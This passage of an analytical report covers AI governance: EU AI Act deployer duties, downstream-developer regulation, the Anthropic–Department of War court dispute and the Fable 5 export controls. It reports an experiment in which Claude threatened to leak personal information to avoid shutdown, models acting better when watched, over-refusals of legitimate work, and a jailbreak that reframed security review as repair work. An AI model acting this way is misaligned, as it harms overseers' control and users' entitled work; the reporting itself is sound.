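Under Article 26, a hospital that deployed such a system would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The duty to suspend covers only the hospital's own use, unlike the Commission's separate power to have a model restricted or recalled.

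These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, Article 26 will oblige deployers to stop using a system in some circumstances, but it won't give them the right to demand that a developer unlock a capability.

Under Article 25, a business takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. If the hospital used a general-purpose assistant to rank emergency patients, it would become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and showing that the system complied with the law.

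The hospital could hardly do this without help from the system's original provider. Under a 2026 amendment, the provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The provider can therefore decide whether deployers who adapt its system this way get help.

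Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 give developers another reason to rule out such uses. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A cautious developer may prefer to forbid high-risk uses everywhere, which would protect the developer but also block a hospital that has a sensible use in mind.

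The Commission has a different test for those who modify a model rather than a system. Under its 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A hospital that trained the model further on its own records would use a tiny fraction of that.

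The threshold exempts small businesses from rules they could not follow, but it is a poor measure of danger. Someone modifying a model can remove its trained refusals with very little computing and would stay far below the threshold.

### Who should answer for a modified model?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) addresses this gap. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model through fine-tuning (further training), scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps) or another technique. A hospital that connects a model to its records and tools could count as one, but a hospital that uses a finished product unchanged does not.

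Deploying businesses can raise the risk by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards, and they may do either by accident. They often lack the information to spot the danger, and the original developer can't predict every modification. There are also a great many of them, ranging from individuals to large corporations.

Williams and colleagues compare several ways for governments to respond. Direct regulation could require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. It would reach the people who create the risk, but it could burden thousands of harmless projects unless the criteria were narrow. Governments could instead make the original developer responsible, for example by requiring it to limit what customers may modify. This is easier to enforce because it involves only a handful of large companies, but it encourages them to restrict too much, and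 a regulator may be unable to intervene directly when their measures fail. The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law (the law of compensation for harm) applies to modifiers.

They recommend guidance for everyone now, and want any rules for the original developers to cover the risks of modification. They would have governments add direct duties only for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level despite those rules. This order seems sensible for hosted models, because the developer controls how customers can fine-tune them. But it depends on that control, which a developer gives up by publishing the model's weights.

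Gardhouse and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. The model's developer is best placed to stop it from reproducing sensitive training data, because otherwise every business using the model would have to build the same safeguard. Other risks appear only once a business has connected an agent to particular tools. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who had little practical control over the risks.

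### Wang's case for the deployer

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) makes the most direct argument for giving deployers authority. For AI agents that act inside organisations, Wang proposes that developers decide whether to release a dangerous capability at all, because they see the danger first. The organisation that authorises a particular action and bears its consequences would decide whether that action goes ahead. Where both kinds of risk are serious, in this proposal, both the developer and the organisation would have to approve.

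Wang deliberately uses ordinary examples. One agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm, and whether it should depends on whether the firm is an approved recipient and the account belongs to the company. Another wants to change the settings of a payment service. The developer sees just another command, but the business knows whether the change is routine or could stop payments. A third could grant a contractor emergency access to a system, and only the organisation knows who may approve the exception. A developer that made these decisions would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence".

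Wang scores the two approaches on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement survive a change of AI supplier or software? | Weak | Strong |
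| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that stands up to later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Does it take account of dangers that developers see early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few companies still more power? | Weak | Strong |

The scores are Wang's own judgements. "Moderate" looks generous to deployers on frontier risk, since Wang concedes that downstream businesses can't reliably observe some dangers in time. The six criteria also can't count equally, because a missed biological threat is worse than an untidy approval record.

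Wang also promotes a design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. It attaches a certificate to each significant action and follows the action through five checkpoints: whether it is admissible, when it opens, what it assumes, who approves it, and how it ends. The certificate is meant to stay usable when the business changes its AI supplier. The comparison therefore uses portability and good records as criteria, and both are selling points of this design. Wang acknowledges being close to its implementation and warns that this may bias the analysis.

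Wang cites public frameworks from five jurisdictions as support. The EU's is the most favourable to developers' authority, because providers have heavy duties and design the human oversight that deployers carry out. Wang classes two frameworks as strongly favouring deployers. Under the voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards body, each organisation manages risk according to its own needs and tolerance. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents holds the organisations that deploy them accountable and calls for meaningful human control. Wang classes Japan's guidelines, which are addressed to businesses that use AI, as favouring deployers. Canada's voluntary code gives developers and managers of AI systems complementary roles, and Wang places it somewhere in the middle.

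This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Wang's. It shows that governments hold deployers responsible for what they do with AI, but not that governments give them the final say. A lorry driver, for example, is responsible for driving safely but isn't allowed to remove the speed limiter.

In an IBM survey that Wang cites, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Wang concludes that deployers need more authority, but one could equally conclude that developers should take more of the blame.

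### Where a capability ends and an action begins

Wang's division works well for the payment service. The developer has no reason to care about one company's settings, and letting the company decide them would harm nobody else. The division works less well for the hospital engineer, who wants the model to write an attack on the hospital's own software. Writing the attack is an action within the hospital's authority but also a dangerous capability, so the developer's classifier has to allow both or block both.

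In July, hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's records of a break-in. Its staff were entitled to read those logs, and the models' developers had not intended to stop them. Giving someone final authority over the models' actions would not have helped, because the restriction took effect before there was any action to approve.

Wang proposes that developers address this sort of difficulty by sharing more of what they know and offering access in tiers according to risk. The verified-access schemes already use such tiers, though the developer still decides. For capabilities that could hurt people outside the organisation, a deployer can't reasonably claim much more than that, provided it can complain to someone other than the developer.

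### Hidden dangers, outsiders and permissive suppliers

A deployer can know its own business well but misjudge the model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude worked in a simulated company with access to its emails and a broad instruction to advance an aim such as American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they relented. A deployer could not have foreseen this threat from the instruction. Some models also behave better when they expect someone to be watching, so a business that tests an agent before using it may see better behaviour than it gets later.

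Wang replies that this calls for better warnings from developers and doesn't justify handing them every decision. Wang is right about ordinary decisions, such as which law firm may receive a file, but assumes that developers will provide the warnings. Wang's own evidence suggests otherwise. The average score on an index of how open AI developers are about their models fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Wang treats this decline as a reason not to trust developers with more power, but it also leaves deployers less able to use any power they gain. Large banks may have people who can interpret a technical risk report, but most clinics don't.

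Another problem is that "whoever bears the consequences" is not always the deployer. A company bears the loss when its agent loses its money, but when a landlord's agent wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant loses the flat and the landlord may never hear about it. If a company unlocks help with cyberattacks and an employee misuses it, the victim may be a stranger in another country. The deployer bears some of the consequences through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, but only if someone traces the harm back to it and it can afford to pay.

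Defenders of deployers can fairly say that developers don't bear these losses either. Clearer liability would make both bear more of them, which is one attraction of the tort-law option that Williams and colleagues describe. But liability does little about disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them. Compensation comes too late for those, so somebody has to prevent them.

When many businesses decide separately, unlocking capabilities is riskier than restricting them because it can harm outsiders. If a company restricts its assistant too tightly, its own users suffer, and they can complain or leave. But if even one company in hundreds unlocks a dangerous capability by mistake, the other companies' caution doesn't protect outsiders. Letting each company decide therefore in effect leaves the decision to the least careful one. As an illustration, suppose 500 companies could each unlock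 the same capability, and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of doing so carelessly. The chance that at least one would is about 92 percent. Real companies share advisers and make similar mistakes, so the true figure would differ.

Wang considers a related objection, that businesses vary in skill and a single developer's rule would at least be consistent. Wang replies that developers can supply minimum safeguards, to which each business adds its own rules. This is a good answer as long as every developer supplies those safeguards.

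Competition makes that doubtful, because customers frustrated by one developer's safeguards can switch to another developer. Wang wants businesses to be able to change suppliers without losing their approval records. This would protect them from a developer that abuses its position, but it would also make it easier to leave a careful developer for a lax one. The largest customers can put the most pressure on developers, and a military customer can apply kinds of pressure that no hospital can.

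Some customers prefer a more restricted model. A bank, for example, has to satisfy its regulators and may pay more for a supplier with a good safety record. But a business that cares mainly about getting the work done has little reason to consider the danger to strangers. Wang would let public policy impose duties on developers. For the most dangerous capabilities, a common legal minimum would stop customers from escaping restrictions by changing suppliers. Above that minimum, a developer that is too strict and loses a customer mostly harms itself.

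## Can a developer limit how a government uses its model?

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) pressed Anthropic to drop two restrictions on Claude. When the company refused, the department declared it a risk to national security, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws. The dispute is separate from the June 2026 export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

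### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a more permissive policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

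In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Under such a term, the supplier can't forbid a legal use that it considers dangerous or wrong. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

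On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services. The department and Anthropic also disagreed over a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. Media accounts in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use, but officials now doubted whether Claude would keep working when they needed it.

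Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

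Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and the letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

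### Why two courts heard the case

The department relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive information technology. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
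| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic could challenge the designation | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

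Both laws require the official to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 Act requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them, so Anthropic sued both there and in another court on 9 March.

The two courts' early rulings differed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her order was appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

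### The San Francisco ruling

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before punishing it, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows.

Much of Lin's order concerns what Anthropic could do to a model that the department was already using. Michael's four-page memorandum, the entire rationale for the designation, warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model on the department's systems. The model stays as it is until the customer replaces it with a new version. The department and outside cloud companies test each version before approving it.

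The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers' remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostile statements in the press. Lin treated this as evidence of retaliation.

She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat. Officials kept negotiating with the company afterwards, and several agencies worked with it on its Mythos model. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

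Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but the orders of 27 February went much further. Under them, a software company with a military contract couldn't have used Claude even to write its marketing. Section 3252 doesn't give the Secretary the power to impose such a boycott or to ban a supplier from other agencies.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

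The majority relied on the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which includes anyone who might "manipulate" how a product is designed or run to "deny" its function. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The majority didn't think a bad motive was necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

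Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models helped it less with the appeals court than it had in San Francisco, because the majority reasoned that the department will need newer versions and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains one. The department, the majority said, can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

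Katsas and Rao allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. They excused the lack of advance notice because the department explained its decision on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to reverse it. On free speech, they found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

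The argument about newer versions has some merit, since no army wants to use the same model forever, but the department can test a new version and reject it. Tests might miss a rare refusal, but they should show whether Claude still performs ordinary military tasks.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover nearly every software company, because nearly all of them limit what their products do. A maker that programs its drones to stay away from airports, for example, seems to have manipulated their operation to deny a function. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but this ruling gives him a lot of discretion on both findings.

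Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. Anthropic had told the department about its restrictions and enforced them openly. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

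The majority can reply that Congress used broader words in the 2018 Act than in section 3252. Replacing "an adversary" with "any person" changes who can create a risk, which doesn't answer Henderson's argument about what that person must do. Replacing "subvert" with "manipulate" helps the majority more. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

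The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts disagree about motive, even though the same officials made both designations in the same week. Michael's memorandum supports either view, because he complains in it about both Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the press. Lin also had to explain the government-wide ban and the boycott, which are much harder to justify as a dispute over a contract term.

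Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it, and contractors can still use it for unrelated business.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed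 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The case for the government

The government's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do because voters elect them and don't elect Anthropic's management. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this view, stating that the president and the Secretary must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If every supplier could prohibit lawful operations, a commander would need to know the policies of dozens of companies, and those policies might conflict.

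The department also knows much more about the context of an operation, including the target, the legal authority and the alternatives. Anthropic can't even see the prompts, and a developer without that information would be guessing if it tried to judge individual operations.

The second argument is about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be sure what it will be able to do. For example, Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an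 officer facing an incoming attack may not have time to make that call.

The department had also come to depend on Claude. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* described it as the only commercial AI system approved for classified use. Losing such a supplier would do the department real damage, even with fair warning.

This argument is strongest against a company that wants to approve operations one by one. It is weaker against two fixed prohibitions that the department knew about when it signed the contract, because the department could plan to use something else for the prohibited tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large model, including the ones the department would buy instead.

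### The case for the developer

Businesses normally decide what they sell and on what terms. The customer can accept, bargain or go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also wanted limits because it had tested Claude and thought the model would make mistakes if it controlled weapons, which a good military customer would want to know. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail at high speed should be able to refuse to sell them for racing cars.

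That reasoning applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a problem of reliability. But it also objected that AI could make surveillance too effective for existing law. Knowing the model well doesn't give a company special authority on how much surveillance a society should accept.

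Restricting a model to lawful uses is a weak limit when the law lags behind the technology. Suppose the law allows an agency to buy location records without a warrant. Analysts reading the records themselves could follow only a few people, but a model could combine the records with other data and profile everyone in a city, with no change in the law. The agency's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether this was legal, and people who never learned about the programme could hardly challenge it in court.

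The government can answer that Congress should update the law. That is the better solution in principle, but it may take years, and a contract can set limits until then. Pentagon officials told Fox News that they already prohibit both disputed uses. If so, accepting Anthropic's terms would have changed little in practice. But the department can change its own policy alone, while changing the contract would require Anthropic's consent, so both sides had a reason to fight over the terms.

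### Does the First Amendment protect a model's restrictions?

Anthropic's free-speech claim in court concerned retaliation for its public views. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in San Francisco, argues that the First Amendment also protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards.

In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden bases a different argument on the Supreme Court case *303 Creative v. Elenis*. A web designer who opposed same-sex marriage wanted to make wedding websites, but not for gay couples. The Court held that Colorado couldn't force her to create an expressive work with a message she rejected.

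Özden, who was a law student when he wrote the article, sees Claude as a similar work. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that expresses the company's values, and throughout training its employees judge questions such as whether the model refuses too often. The weights then carry those values, much as a website's code carries its designer's words. In his view, if a government made Anthropic rewrite the constitution and train a new model, that would be compelled speech.

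This argument doesn't depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech, a difficult question that also affects liability for defamation. Özden also thinks a theory based on the answers would leave a gap. A government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude, then take the weights and run the model itself, and the answers would no longer be Anthropic's.

Özden's theory could obstruct AI regulation, because courts would apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass, to laws about the values developers may give their models. His example is a law against knowingly training civilian robots to kill. Legislators could avoid the problem by banning killings by robots and letting companies choose how to comply, perhaps with a software filter or a hardware lock. Özden thinks having no protection would be worse, because a government could then require all models to support the president.

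The theory doesn't fit this dispute very well. Özden assumes that only a rewritten constitution could have satisfied the department, but the restrictions under negotiation were contract terms, which Anthropic could have deleted without changing the weights. If Claude Gov refused the disputed tasks, which Özden considers likely, the department might also have needed the model retrained. In *303 Creative*, Colorado was regulating a business, whereas the department was a customer. Both sides in that case also agreed that the websites were expressive, but a government would surely dispute that weights are. The argument would be more useful against an order under the Defense Production Act to retrain a model. Neither court ruled on that argument.

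### Three powers of a supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. His accusation conflated three powers: declining to sell a model, setting conditions on its sale, and changing it after the sale.

Neither ruling took away a developer's power to decline a sale. The Defense Production Act could have, but Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts didn't have to decide whether he could compel a developer to supply or retrain a model. The government did limit how quickly Anthropic could leave. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company failed to cooperate during a six-month phase-out.

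Both cases were mainly about setting conditions. The D.C. Circuit didn't order Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions, but under its ruling the department may stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, as well as buy a different model itself. That makes insisting on a condition much more expensive for a developer. Lin's ruling protects a developer from punishment for its opinions, and from section 3252 when it hasn't tried to subvert anything, but it doesn't oblige the government to buy on the developer's terms.

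Whether a developer can change a model after selling it depends on where the model runs. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers on models it hosts at any time, as biologists using Fable 5 found. In 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, Anthropic worked to fix the problem. It couldn't make such changes to Claude Gov on the department's systems because it had no access to the model there.

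The D.C. Circuit blurred this distinction by counting training future versions as a way to manipulate the product. A future version is better understood as a separate sale, which the department can decline while the old version keeps working. Because a supplier might stop supplying the military at a bad moment, a contract can require a copy that the supplier cannot alter, a long notice period and support during the move to a replacement. Those terms would protect operations but would not settle who decides which uses are acceptable.

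### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Lin's order describes a leaked memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees a few days later that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to Techdirt.

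If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, it could interrupt an operation, which Anthropic's two contractual prohibitions could not do. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, that would make the safety layer the more dangerous restriction. The department was still willing to sign, which suggests that it cared more about who had the final say on lawful use than about getting an unrestricted model.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. In a January memo, he told officials to demand "any lawful use" terms from all of them. Employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. But if the department someday wants an autonomous weapon and the law allows it, it can ask a more willing supplier, so a prohibition covering every model would have to come from Congress.

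## What happened when the United States ordered a model restricted?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, and most users didn't get the models back until 1 July. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model. It was acting as a regulator, whereas in the Pentagon dispute it had been a customer that disliked a supplier's terms.

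### From release to shutdown

Officials were already unhappy with how Anthropic was sharing Mythos. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Export controls require a licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign person. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a telecoms firm without any such threat, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera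 and Nolan that the company did so quickly once the government asked.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Government testers had examined it beforehand, and the company says it had explicit approval for the release. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threatened the financial system. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

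The government phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes three calls between Amodei and senior officials, who urged him to take the model down. He asked for more time and information and made no commitment. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

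Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

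### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, set out the administration's case on 13 June. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Officials told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

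Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Accounts of the negotiations differed too. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", while a person close to Anthropic said there had been no begging, only a 90-minute deadline. Both could be describing the same afternoon, because a deadline set at 1 p.m. ran out almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the two sides talked in the meantime.

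Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't share the details. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had promptly notified Anthropic, and that Jassy raised the matter on a White House call arranged for another purpose. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Politico heard instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Either way, a malicious report is unlikely, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. That doesn't show the finding was dangerous, though.

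The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked directly for a security review but helped when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day and want a model that helps them.

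Anthropic's later tests support much of what she wrote. Anthropic reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model the company tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its lightest, could write the same code.

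Amazon's researchers had therefore got nothing out of Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. But flaws that a weak model can find are a poor test of what a strong model will do for someone who has got past its safeguards. A better experiment would use the same technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't report running that experiment. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as threats because they hadn't passed the bar Mythos set, which implies that the same gap in safeguards matters more in a stronger model.

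Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, and reported that it did so in over 99 percent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new wordings. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so outsiders can't calculate the burden on programmers. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. She was too pessimistic about blocking this one technique but right about the side effects.

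Anthropic partly reversed this with Fable 5.1, which lets ordinary users search for software flaws. Defenders had had time to repair many flaws by then, which may have made the search safer. Still, it is hard to believe that finding a few known flaws was an emergency in June when ordinary users were allowed to look for new ones so soon afterwards.

### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify what needs a licence, and for which destinations and recipients. The bureau normally changes these rules in public.

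An "is informed" letter is faster. The bureau privately tells one company that a certain export now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere rather than particular customers. This meant anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

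Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers exports that could serve military intelligence in a handful of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He wrote that military-intelligence users might get hold of the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he never identified the military-intelligence uses the models would supposedly enable. The provision is also an odd basis for a ban that covered Canadians, because it applies to only a few countries and Canada isn't one of them.

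He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, on interim controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the same section calls for. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, testified at a July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter doesn't need one.

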